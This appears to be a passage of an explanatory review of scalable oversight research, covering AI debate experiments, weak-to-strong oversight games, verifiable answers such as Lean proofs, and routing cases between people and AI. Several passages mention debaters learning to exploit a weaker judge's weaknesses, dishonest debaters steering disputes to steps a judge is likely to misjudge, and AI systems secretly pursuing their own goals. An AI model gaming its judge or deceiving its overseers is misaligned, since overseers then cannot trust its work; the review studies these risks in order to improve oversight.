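Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing a skill gap in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people online and asked about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life" and supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The debaters had no hidden text to quote, so people had to choose between experts who contradicted each other.

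Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent in the main debate group and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent in the consultancy group. The debate group started below the 50 percent expected from guessing, possibly by chance, so some of its rise may have happened without the debate. Two other groups also read a debate before discussing it, and their accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 percent and from 50.5 to 54.3 percent. Neither rise was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The percentages imply that accuracy across all three debate groups rose from about 48 to 59 percent, which is probably a better estimate of the benefit than the main group's 16 points.

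The gain from debate is still useful, because people were guessing beforehand. But they were still wrong about two times in five after the debate. The consultancy group's lower final score could be due to chance, since the group had only about 80 people. People who started out less confident gained about 4 points more than the others, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

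The debates helped more when the researchers combined people's judgments. The accuracy of group votes weighted by confidence rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other brought no further gain.

AI judges would be cheaper than people, but their results were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, which could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Carro and colleagues also describe two 2026 experiments that used debate to train models. In one, training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the other, debate training led to less of this exploitation than ordinary training on AI feedback.

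### What happens as the AI gets stronger?

A method that works with today's models may fail if the AI improves and the judge doesn't. Engels and colleagues studied this in 2025 by treating oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger AI. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarizes their results for four games: debate, the party game Mafia, a search for backdoors in code, and a set of "wargames".

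They measured the gap between the players with Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. In its standard form, the weaker player's chance of winning is

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

A player has an even chance against an equal, a 36 percent chance against someone rated 100 points higher, and a 9 percent chance against someone rated 400 points higher. The rules of an oversight game may favor one side, so the same gap in general ability can lead to different results in different games. Of the four games, debate was the one where overseers succeeded most often at a given gap, but in all four they succeeded less often as the AI they oversaw became stronger.

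One response is to oversee in stages, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks one stronger still. Each gap is smaller, but every stage has to work. Suppose an overseer succeeds 40 percent of the time across a large gap. If halving the gap raises this to 70 percent, two independent stages both succeed 49 percent of the time, which is better than using a single stage. If halving it raises the rate only to 60 percent, both succeed just 36 percent of the time, which is worse.

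Recchia and colleagues doubt that the debate results show much about checking. Stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters made little difference. But the questions never got harder, so the stronger judges may have done better because they knew more of the answers. A better test would make the questions harder as the debaters improved.

### When the pieces still need judgment

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that splitting up a hard question may leave people with pieces they still can't judge. They consider plans to have AI agents do much of the research on making future AI safe. That research would have to end in an estimate of how likely the next system is to be secretly pursuing its own goals.

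A critic or debate could divide that estimate into smaller questions. Some would have clear answers, such as whether a program ran correctly, but experts might disagree about others. For example, if researchers trained a small model to misbehave and studied how to detect it, someone would have to judge how well the results apply to a much more capable system. Existing methods assume that one person can judge each question clearly and correctly.

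Bowkis and colleagues also give the natural reply that the pieces only need to be easier than the whole. They consider it an open question how often the pieces are easier in safety research.

Making the judgment a little easier may not be enough, though. Suppose a person has a 60 percent chance of judging a long argument correctly as a whole, and a 90 percent chance of judging each of its ten steps correctly. If all ten judgments have to be right and their errors are independent, the person's chance of success going step by step is only 35 percent. Debate could avoid this because the opponent attacks only the weakest step, so the judge has to decide just that one. But a dishonest debater would try to move the dispute to the step the judge is most likely to get wrong, where the judge's chance of being right may be far below 90 percent.

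The answers also have to be put back together. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next AI is safe but all rely on the same assumption about how AI systems behave. If that assumption is false, all ten may fail, even though a reviewer could find nothing wrong with any one of them. The doctor who treats an AI's rereading of her own evidence as a second opinion has a similar problem. Current forms of debate have no good way to deal with shared assumptions like these.

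### Critics that share the author's mistakes

A critic can't point out a mistake it would make itself. Saunders and colleagues trained the same model to write summaries and criticize them, so that the critic would recognize any error the writer recognized. But the writer and critic may also misunderstand the same things. The debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiment were also copies of one model. If both copies have the same false belief, the one defending the truth may fail to make its best argument.

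A model may detect that an answer is flawed without being able to explain why. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote more helpful critiques and generally got better at criticizing their own answers, even as those answers became harder to fault. But they found no clear sign that models' ability to explain flaws was catching up with their ability to detect them. A person who sees only the written critique may therefore miss a flaw that the model could detect.

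Bowkis and colleagues expect training to make the mistakes that AI models share harder for people to notice. If developers reward work that human reviewers approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be ones reviewers miss. An AI critic trained on the same data may miss them too. If the critic reports no errors, that would reassure the reviewer without being much evidence that the work is sound.

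Discussion among AI judges may help more when the judges are different models. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, panels of seven AI judges read a debate and then discussed it. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent in panels of different models. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 50.9 to 48.1 percent, a change that could be due to chance. The variety of models may not explain the whole difference, because the mixed panels included models that may have been better judges, and the researchers gave the mixed panels' members different personal backgrounds to imitate.

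## When is an answer hard to find but easy to check?

Critics and debates are useful only if the disputed point is easier to judge than the answer as a whole. For some tasks people need neither, because they can quickly check the whole answer themselves.

Suppose someone wants to find two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is 8,633. If she tries dividing by each prime number in turn, she will succeed on her 24th attempt, with 89. If an AI proposes 89 and 97, she can confirm the answer with a single multiplication. For much longer numbers, the search can take a computer years, while the multiplication still takes an instant.

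Answers that are hard to find but easy to check are a serious objection to the idea that people are least able to check AI where it helps them most. That idea assumes that people get worse at checking as problems get harder for them, but someone who could never factor a large number can still reject every wrong pair of factors by multiplying them. Some research mathematics is similar. An AI settled the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem about polynomials, in July 2026, and according to Fortune (2026), others had verified the result by the next morning.

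A quick check may only show that an answer is wrong, though. If the AI proposes 83 and 103, she can reject them at once but still has to find the right factors.

### Explanations that let people verify an answer

Fok and Weld base their theory of AI explanations on this difference between solving and checking. They argue that an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer, and that it matters much less whether the explanation truthfully describes how the AI reached that answer. For example, a route drawn through a maze is useful even if the AI found the exit in some other way.

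Computer science has a family of problems whose answers can be hard to find but are easy to check. For example, it can take an enormous search to find out whether three colors are enough to color a network so that no two connected points match. But anyone can check a finished coloring by looking at each connection once.

To support the theory, Fok and Weld classified 29 tests of explanations from earlier research. They judged that in 24 of them the explanation did not let people verify the answer, usually because it only indicated what had influenced the AI. People and AI together outperformed both people alone and AI alone in just three of these 24, and in those three they also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence. People and AI together outperformed both in all five tests where the explanation allowed verification. The two groups differ sharply, but Fok and Weld already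 knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification, and there were only five tests in the second group.

Highlighting a passage that supports an AI's answer can make some answers easy to check, but not others. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that says so, the reader only has to read that sentence. If it says that a film review is positive and highlights some praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest, because the reviewer may conclude that the film is terrible.

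Even a maze allows only a partial check. A route that passes through a wall is wrong, but the maze may still have a valid one. And if the question is which of three exits is closest, a valid route to one of them gives little information about the other two. Drawing the shortest route to each exit would help, and Fok and Weld expect it to solve this problem, but people would still have to trust that each route was the shortest.

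### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested a similar theory on 731 people recruited online. Participants had to pick the true exit of each maze from four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route always went through a wall.

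The first experiment used small (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) and large (50 by 50) mazes. Without routes, people accepted more wrong suggestions on the medium mazes than on the small ones. Adding routes sharply reduced how often people accepted wrong suggestions on the large mazes, but made no clear difference on the other two sizes. If the published estimate is in log-odds, as it appears to be, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion on the large mazes were nearly six times as high without routes. In the biography experiment, by contrast, highlighted words seemed to help only on easy decisions.

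The form of the explanation mattered too. In the second experiment, people read the route as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", and had to trace it themselves. They accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people who saw no route. The list contained the same information as the drawing but took much more work to check.

The researchers then made the mistakes even more obvious by turning the line blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion. But a program that can detect that its route crosses a wall could withhold the route instead of asking a person to check it.

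Vasconcelos and colleagues think people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. In their fourth experiment, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In their fifth, people could do mazes with only the AI's suggestion or accept less pay to get an explanation too. Out of 100 credits, they gave up about 17 more for a drawn route on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for a drawn route than for written directions.

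These experiments provide good evidence that people will check an AI's work on laborious tasks if checking is easy enough. They provide less evidence about tasks that people are likely to get wrong. In pilot tests, people working alone solved 83.5 percent of the mazes across all three sizes, so most could find the exit if they kept at it. Paying people can make them try harder, but it can't give them knowledge they lack. Every wrong route also visibly crossed a wall, so nobody had to reject a plausible-looking answer.

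### Why an ambiguous diagnosis is different from a long maze

A larger maze takes longer to solve, but each step of a route is no harder to check. Everyone knows that a route can't go through a wall, and everything else they need to check it is on the page.

Fok and Weld draw on older research into when one member of a group can convince the others of an answer. The group needs a shared way of reasoning and enough information to settle the question. Members who couldn't find the answer must know enough to recognize it, and the member who has it needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. A large maze meets all these conditions if someone draws the route.

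A diagnosis based on a photograph of a puzzling spot on the skin may be hard to check. A family doctor might not know enough to recognize a correct diagnosis, even if an AI points out the spot's uneven border and color. She could learn what to look for, but the photograph might still not contain enough information to confirm the diagnosis.

Suppose 70 percent of spots that look like this one are harmless and 30 percent are melanomas. "Harmless" is then the more likely answer, but the photograph cannot show whether this patient's spot is a melanoma. The doctor could check whether the AI's "70 percent" is accurate by following many patients with similar spots. That would help her decide when to order a biopsy, but only the biopsy would settle the diagnosis.

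Fok and Weld make a similar point about predicting whether someone will commit another crime or repay a loan. Two loan applicants with identical records can receive the same prediction, and then one repays while the other defaults. When the lender made the decision, nothing in either file could have shown which prediction was wrong.

### Proofs that a computer can check

At the other extreme, some proofs are so difficult that almost nobody can follow them, but a computer can still check them. In October 2026, OpenAI released AI-written solutions to 372 mathematical problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are extremely hard to solve even approximately.

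Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that this proof and some of the others came with versions for the proof-checking program Lean, but that people still understood hardly any of them. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for years but could not read the paper without AI help. About three weeks later, after studying the proof with colleagues and an AI, she was giving talks about it. Mathematicians therefore had strong evidence that the conjecture was true well before they could explain why.

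The following month, Anthropic released a Lean-verified proof that VP ≠ VNP. It concerns the permanent of a table of numbers, which has the same formula as the determinant but without the minus signs. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that the determinant takes relatively few additions and multiplications to compute, but the permanent takes far more as the table grows. Lean can check even very long proofs, such as the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also from November 2026.

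In Lean, a person or an AI writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language. A small part of the program, the kernel, then checks that the proof establishes the theorem. De Moura, who created Lean, stresses that users have to trust only the kernel, not whoever or whatever wrote the proof. Lean also has several independent kernels, so a bug in one need not affect the others.

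People must still judge whether the formal statement matches what they meant. One of de Moura's examples is a proof that the square of an odd number is odd. It defines a number n as odd if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k. If someone accidentally left out the "+ 1", the definition would describe even numbers instead. Lean would still accept a proof of the mistaken theorem, because the square of an even number is even.

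Such a mistake can be subtle in advanced mathematics. *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false*, a Lean proof from 2026, concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Its documentation shows the formal theorem beside Erdős's 1946 conjecture so readers can compare the two. According to the theorem, for every positive number C, some large sets of points have more than n^(1 + C/log log n) such pairs. Changing "every" to "some" would turn the statement into a result that Erdős had already proved.

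Readers also have to make sure that the proof doesn't assume what it is supposed to establish, because Lean lets users add new axioms or mark an unproved step with the word "sorry" and fill it in later. A computer can check for both. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, which describes a proof that took the company's AI about eleven days, states that the finished proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and has no steps marked "sorry".

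In the comments on Fortnow's earlier post, *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), one reader suggests that an error in the problem statement is more likely than a bug in Lean. Another warns that people who don't know Lean can't tell what they have formalized. Fortnow notes that people no longer need to write Lean code, because an AI can do it for them. This makes reading the statement more important, since the same AI may have written both the theorem and its proof. Similarly, the organizers of Lean's AI formalization leaderboard carefully review new problems before accepting them, but verify the solutions automatically.

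A correct statement can still mislead someone who doesn't understand it. Lean can confirm the theorem that VP ≠ VNP, but not that the theorem has the consequences people hope for. Fortnow explains that it doesn't settle the more famous question of whether P equals NP, because it covers only calculations built from additions and multiplications, and ordinary computation may be more powerful.

### Looking up evidence in court files

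Most work has no formal proof, but an AI can still make some of it easier to check by pointing to evidence. One example is the review of default judgments, which a court can issue when someone who is sued over a debt doesn't respond. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County has to review as many as 30,000 requests for these judgments a year, and its attorneys spend about four minutes on each. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt cases in which the court had granted the request. They found that 4 percent had defects that should have prevented any judgment, and 10 percent had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount.

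The researchers then asked 66 law students to review cases averaging about 55 pages. Some students had help from an AI assistant, which judged whether each case met seven legal requirements and quoted the relevant passages or tables. The assistant's software discarded any quotation it could not find in the original files. The reference standard was the majority verdict of three law students trained to assess the cases.

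Averaged over the seven requirements, the assistant raised students' accuracy from 88.4 to 93.7 percent and made them 26 percent faster. They gained most on requirements that involved searching the file for a particular fact. For example, accuracy on the date of the last payment rose from 78 to 88 percent, and students spent 34 percent less time on it. Checking who had owned the debt required more reasoning, and the improvements in accuracy and speed on that requirement were not statistically significant.

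The students corrected more than half of the AI's mistakes, although they also accepted some that students working alone had avoided. But they were only 1 percentage point more accurate than the assistant alone, which was right 92.7 percent of the time, so they must also have rejected a fair number of its correct recommendations.

Most of the gain also came from students no longer rejecting things that met the requirement. The published figures imply about 76 more correct decisions with the assistant than without it, out of 1,428 in each group. About 68 of these were wrong rejections avoided, and only about 8 were defects that students would otherwise have missed. There were few defects to find, so this doesn't show that the assistant is bad at exposing them. Still, a reviewer can confirm that a document is in the file by checking a quotation from it, but has to search the whole file to confirm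 that one is missing.

### Checking what an AI agent did

This problem is worse when an AI searches the web instead of a fixed set of documents. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that operates a web browser and logs its actions. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

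One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. The arithmetic was easy to check, but checking it would not have shown that the price was an estimate.

The second study compared three ways of summarizing the agent's work. Participants recognized 39 percent of wrong answers with a flowchart of its actions, 52 percent with a short text that linked to screenshots, and 65 percent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the formats, so the comparison is only suggestive. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, but a reasonable plan can still fail if the agent carries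 out one step badly.

The researchers then built an interface that linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the full log. They compared it with the ordinary log on a set of answers, half of them right and half wrong. Accuracy rose from 72.9 percent with the ordinary log to 77.1 percent with the new interface, a gain of only two correct judgments out of 48. The published figures imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so both extra correct judgments came from accepting right answers that participants using the ordinary log had doubted.

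The new interface made people more confident, especially when they were wrong. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8, while their confidence in the right answers they accepted fell from 5.0 to 4.7. Low confidence had been a useful sign that an accepted answer might be wrong, but it no longer was with the new interface. These figures come from very few people, but they are a good reason not to judge an interface by how confident its users feel.

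Part of the trouble may be that the list showed a green check mark whenever the agent's log recorded a requirement as met, even if the agent had not met it. Participants could check the linked page, but they could not easily tell whether the agent had missed a better source. The law students had a closed file and a fixed list of legal requirements, whereas the agent's users had to decide for themselves what a complete search would involve.

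### Code review and tests

Programmers can check some AI-written code by running it. A test runs the code on an input and compares the output with the expected result, which can take seconds even when the code took hours to write. But each test covers only the behavior that someone thought to specify. Suppose a shop offers a discount to customers aged 65 and over, and an AI misreads this as "over 65". If it writes both the code and the tests from that misreading, every test may pass even though the program charges 65-year-olds full price.

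De Moura began Lean as a project for proving that code is correct. Such a proof can cover every possible input, but it would not solve this problem either, because someone could prove that the program follows the wrong rule.

Reviewers can catch mistakes that tests miss, but reviewing takes time and they often fail, as the programmers in the CriticGPT experiment did. Suppose a company tells its developers to use AI to double their output. They propose twice as many code changes, and the share that the company later reverses does not rise.

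This would be reassuring about mistakes bad enough for someone to notice and undo. But even if the share stays the same, doubling the number of changes doubles the number of reversals. Developers also fix many faulty changes with another change instead of reversing them. A security flaw may go unnoticed for years, and nobody may bother to remove code that works but serves no purpose.

A steady reversal rate also doesn't show that people reviewed the code well. The rate would be the same if the AI's code was good enough to approve without reading. To measure how well reviewers check code, researchers would have to plant realistic bugs, or audit a random sample of approved changes, and count the mistakes reviewers missed.

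The table compares the tasks in this section, assuming the person has the basic knowledge the task requires but is not a leading expert.

| Task | Finding an answer | Checking a proposed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Small maze | Easy | Easy |
| Large maze | Slow | Easy with the route drawn, slow with only an exit named |
| Factoring a long number | Very hard | Easy, by multiplying |
| Research proof written in Lean | Very hard | Automatic for the proof, but the statement may need an expert |
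| Finding a fact in a court file | Slow | Easy from a quotation, slow if the AI reports that the fact is missing |
| Answering a question from the web | Slow | Fairly easy for facts the AI found, hard for sources it overlooked |
| Changing a computer program | Easy to very hard | Easy for behavior that good tests cover, hard for the rest |
| Diagnosing an ambiguous spot from a photograph | Hard | Hard without a biopsy |
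| Predicting whether a borrower will repay | Easy to guess, hard to get right | Impossible until the loan is due |

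## Should the hardest cases go to the person, the AI or both?

When nobody can quickly check an answer, as with an ambiguous spot on the skin, a clinic can still decide in advance who should give it. The doctor or the program could diagnose alone, or the doctor could decide after seeing the program's answer. This last option is often not the most accurate, even though it sounds safest.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper expressed differences in standard deviations so that it could combine different kinds of score. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

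Whether combining a person with the AI helped depended heavily on which was better alone. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations where they were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better.

This is partly because the person made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the combinations. When the person is stronger than the AI, the pair beats both members if the AI's advice helps at all. When the AI is stronger, the pair beats both only if the person corrects more of the AI's answers than they make wrong.

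Another reason, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, is that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. They point to two tasks from one set of experiments. The AI was right 73 percent of the time on both. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI. People identifying birds went from 81 to 90 percent.

These figures fit the suggestion. If people can't tell right advice from wrong and switch to the AI's answer in a fixed share of disagreements, their accuracy changes by that share times the AI's accuracy minus their own. On the hotel reviews, the AI was 18 points more accurate, so switching blindly in 78 percent of disagreements would produce the whole gain. On the birds, switching blindly would have made people less accurate.

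The experiments varied widely, and nearly all involved choosing among fixed options. In the few where people created something, such as a text or an image, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only three experiments divided the work between person and AI beforehand. Their average result was positive but far too imprecise to show that dividing the work helps.

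### How to route cases

Routing means sending each case to the person alone, the AI alone or the person with advice, by a rule fixed beforehand. A clinic could build such a rule as follows:

1. Collect past cases with known answers and sort them into bands by the AI's confidence.
2. In each band, measure the accuracy of the person alone, the AI alone and the person with advice.
3. Put a price on mistakes and on the person's time.
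4. Send future cases in each band to whichever option has the lowest total cost.
5. Test the rule on new cases, because the option that won on the old ones may have been lucky.

The following numbers are invented:

| Program's confidence | Spots | Doctor alone | Program alone | Doctor with advice | Most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 85% | 97% | 94% | Program alone |
| Medium | 300 | 75% | 80% | 83% | Doctor with advice |
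| Low | 200 | 70% | 58% | 66% | Doctor alone |

Of the 1,000 spots, the doctor alone gets 790 right, the program alone 841, and the doctor with advice 851. Choosing the most accurate option in each band gets 874 right.

The program's advice improves the doctor's accuracy most in the high-confidence band, by 9 points. But the clinic also has the least reason to involve her there, because the program alone is 3 points more accurate than she is with its help.

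Costs can change the choice. Suppose each reading takes $10 of the doctor's time and each mistake costs $400. In the medium band, involving her prevents 3 mistakes per 100 spots, which saves $1,200 for $1,000 of her time. If a mistake cost only $300, involving her would save only $900 for the same $1,000, so the clinic would do better to use the program alone. In the low band, she is worth paying for whether a mistake costs $300 or $400.

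These bands sort cases by how hard they are for the AI. A clinic could instead sort them by the doctor's confidence, and the German melanoma study suggests that many spots dermatologists are unsure about should go to the AI. But the clinic learns how confident the doctor is only after paying for a reading. If the cases in a band are hard for both the doctor and the AI, those patients may need a biopsy instead.

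### Why so few cases went to assisted radiologists

Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best rule for assigning cases to radiologists, the AI or both in their chest X-ray experiment, in which CheXpert's predictions had not made radiologists more accurate on average. They focused on airspace opacity, and assumed that the AI was free and that a radiologist's reading cost $10. From the radiologists' own treatment recommendations, they estimated that a false alarm was about half as bad as a missed finding. Since nobody knows what a missed finding costs in dollars, they tried a wide range of values.

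If a missed finding costs less than about $100, the best rule sends almost every case to the AI. At higher costs, radiologists handle more cases, but they are involved in only about 51 percent even when mistakes are extremely expensive. In most of those cases, they work without the AI's prediction. Compared with having radiologists read every case alone, the most accurate version of the rule reduces the harm from wrong decisions and saves $4.90 of radiologists' time per patient.

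Radiologists assisted by CheXpert were rarely the best choice. CheXpert's low probabilities helped radiologists, but CheXpert alone did even better on those X-rays. Radiologists did worse when they saw its uncertain predictions than when they worked alone. The predictions also didn't save them any time.

The researchers then repeated the calculation for ideal radiologists, who give the AI's evidence its proper weight and don't count shared evidence twice. Once a missed finding costs more than $100, many more cases go to the radiologist and AI together. Even at $10,000, 21 percent still go to the AI alone, because the ideal radiologist would waste time reaching the same decision. So the argument against using both depends mostly on mistakes that radiologists might learn to avoid.

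The theoretical model by Amin and colleagues leads to a similar conclusion. If the doctor and the AI rely on largely the same evidence, a doctor who double-counts that evidence should never see the AI's answer, and the AI should take over decisions from the unassisted doctor once it is good enough. If they rely on different evidence, the assisted doctor does best for a while. But if the AI keeps improving and the doctor's use of it doesn't, the AI alone eventually does best in both cases.

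### A routing rule tested on new people

A rule that does well on past data may do worse when people work under it. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) therefore predicted how well several rules would work and then tested them with people.

Their method uses an AI that estimates the probability x that a statement is true. The estimates must be calibrated, so that 70 percent of the statements given a 70 percent chance are true. If the AI decides alone, it picks the likelier answer, and its accuracy is the larger of x and 1 − x. Let V(x) be the accuracy of people who have seen the estimate x. The AI should then decide alone wherever

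max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

and people should decide the rest. The researchers call V a sufficient statistic, meaning that a designer needs to know nothing else about how people behave. After measuring it once, they can predict the results of many rules without testing each one. The shortcut works only if people respond to a given estimate in the same way under every rule.

In the first stage, 1,501 Americans each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia. They could search the web and saw estimates from GPT-4o, which had no web access. People were right 73.5 percent of the time and the AI 73.3 percent, but not always on the same statements. When the AI put the chance that a statement was true at 50 percent, people were right 62 percent of the time. When it put the chance below 33 or above 69 percent, they would have done better to follow it.

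In the second stage, about 2,000 other people worked under rules based on these results:

| Rule | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI's estimates | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything with the estimates | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without estimates | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with estimates | 75.1% | 74.9% |

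Seeing the AI's estimates helped people who had to judge every statement, but they still did slightly worse than the AI alone. Letting the AI decide the statements it was confident about and leaving the rest to people worked better than either. Showing people the AI's estimates for the remaining statements added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance.

People ignored good advice mainly because they were too sure of themselves. Of the statements they called certainly false, 29 percent were true. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that correcting this overconfidence alone would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, out of the 2.2 points possible with ideal reasoning. Getting people to give the AI more weight would have added only 0.1. The radiologists, however, did give the AI's evidence too little weight, so training that helps one group may do little for the other.

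The researchers also predicted results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from mid-2026 that was right on 86.4 percent of the statements when it could search the web. The best rule would still send people 13.9 percent of the statements, down from 45.5 percent with GPT-4o, but their help would raise accuracy by only about 0.4 points, compared with 2.3 with GPT-4o. Most of the statements still sent to people lie near the cutoff, where people and the AI do about equally well. The researchers assumed that people would respond to the new model's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's.

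### Advice only when it is likely to help

Where the law requires, or the public wants, a person to make every decision, designers can still choose when to show the AI's advice. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested selective advice with 1,096 crowd workers. For each of 50 American defendants, workers first estimated how likely the defendant was to break the terms of pretrial release. A program then predicted whether a risk algorithm's estimate would be more accurate than the worker's, and showed the algorithm's estimate only if so.

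The researchers scored each final estimate as one minus its squared error. Workers averaged 0.719 with no advice, 0.770 when they always saw it and 0.781 when they saw it selectively. The algorithm alone scored 0.801, although the selectively advised workers beat it on a second measure that penalized large errors less. When the researchers used the true outcomes to show advice only where it was better than the worker's own estimate, the score rose to 0.825. No real system could use those outcomes, but the result suggests how much choosing well when to show advice could help.

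Workers followed selective advice 73.5 percent of the time and constant advice 30.5 percent of the time. Good timing explains only part of the difference, because in another group, which got advice at random moments, people who happened to get less advice also followed it more often. But this group scored only 0.755, so making advice rare isn't enough to make it useful.

Noti and Chen suggest that because people are poor at monitoring algorithms, the AI could take over that job. In their study, this worked better than leaving it to people, but the program misjudged whose estimate was better in about 26 percent of cases. People given selective advice wrongly rated 23 percent of harmless defendants as high risk, compared with 38 percent under constant advice, but they missed 51 percent of those who did break the terms, compared with 42 percent.

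Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, add that disagreeing with an AI takes time, which is wasted if the person then rejects the advice. For a yes/no decision on which the person and the AI disagree, their idea comes down to this:

value of advice = P(person accepts) × [P(AI right) − P(person right)] × cost of a mistake − cost of settling the disagreement

Suppose a program and a doctor disagree in 100 cases, and the program is right in 80 of them and the doctor in the other 20. A doctor who accepts half of the program's advice at random makes 30 fewer mistakes, while one who accepts only 5 percent at random makes 3 fewer. If we count the burden of settling all 100 disagreements as equal to 5 mistakes, the program should advise the first doctor but not the second.

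In simulated decisions about heart disease, loans and staff turnover, advice chosen in this way was more valuable than constant advice. But the tests had no live participants, so the results depend on the researchers' assumptions about how people respond. A drawback of the approach is that the doctors who most stubbornly reject good advice would get the least of it.

### What happens to trust when an AI sometimes abstains?

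When an AI withholds some advice, people may treat the rest of its advice differently. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* reports an experiment in which 455 people made eight decisions about personal finance. One group got advice every time. The other learned that the AI would advise only when its advice seemed helpful, and got none on two of the first six decisions.

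On the last two decisions, when everyone got advice, people who considered themselves expert in finance accepted it 53.3 percent of the time if the AI had sometimes abstained earlier, and 38.2 percent if it had not. Everyone else accepted it slightly less often if the AI had abstained (68.1 percent, compared with 73.4), but that difference could be due to chance.

The AI's abstentions seem to have kept the self-described experts willing to take its advice. When their first answers were wrong, experts who always got advice accepted less of it as the experiment went on, while experts whose AI sometimes abstained did not. Those in the abstention group also found the work less mentally demanding, but they were no more confident in the AI's recommendations.

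The researchers chose at random when the AI would abstain, and all of its advice was sound, so the experiment can't show whether abstention helps people reject bad advice. If abstention just makes confident people more willing to listen, it could also make them easier to mislead. In practice, an AI that abstains when unsure should give better advice on the cases it does answer, but it would be confident in any errors it still made.

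### What can go wrong with routing

Those confident errors are the main weakness of routing by AI confidence. In the invented example, the program makes 15 mistakes in the high-confidence band, and no doctor sees them. Suppose 10 of the 15 are the same rare tumor, which the program always calls benign. The band's accuracy is still 97 percent, so the clinic can't tell from its table that the program misses this tumor. Google DeepMind's AI fact-checker likewise made more than half of its mistakes on sentences that no person would have checked.

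People may behave differently if they see only the cases the AI finds hard. In the routing experiment, people who saw only hard statements did almost exactly as well as predicted, but they judged just eight of them, and the researchers told them what share would be true. A doctor who spends years looking only at puzzling spots might lose her sense of what an ordinary one looks like. She might also become too suspicious, as radiologists seemed to when half the mammograms they reread showed cancer.

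A more basic objection is that sending a case to the AI alone removes the human check instead of improving it. If only the program assesses a spot on a patient's skin, the patient loses the chance that a doctor will remember his father died of melanoma.

A natural objection is that a check protects no one if the checker can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the program is right on 97 of 100 spots, and a doctor who can't tell which answers are wrong overrules it on 10 spots at random. On average, she fixes 0.3 mistakes and spoils 9.7 right answers. If she never overrules it, she changes nothing, and her check may falsely reassure the patient.

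This reply is persuasive for a doctor who has no ability to check the program, but many doctors have a little. On the 500 high-confidence spots, a doctor who lowers accuracy from the program's 97 percent to 94 percent might do so by fixing 5 of its 15 mistakes and changing 20 right answers to wrong ones. That does more harm than good if all mistakes are equally serious. But if the 5 are missed melanomas and the 20 are unnecessary biopsies, her check is worth having if a missed melanoma is more than four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, leaving aside the time she spends. In that case, a routing rule based on accuracy alone would wrongly remove her.

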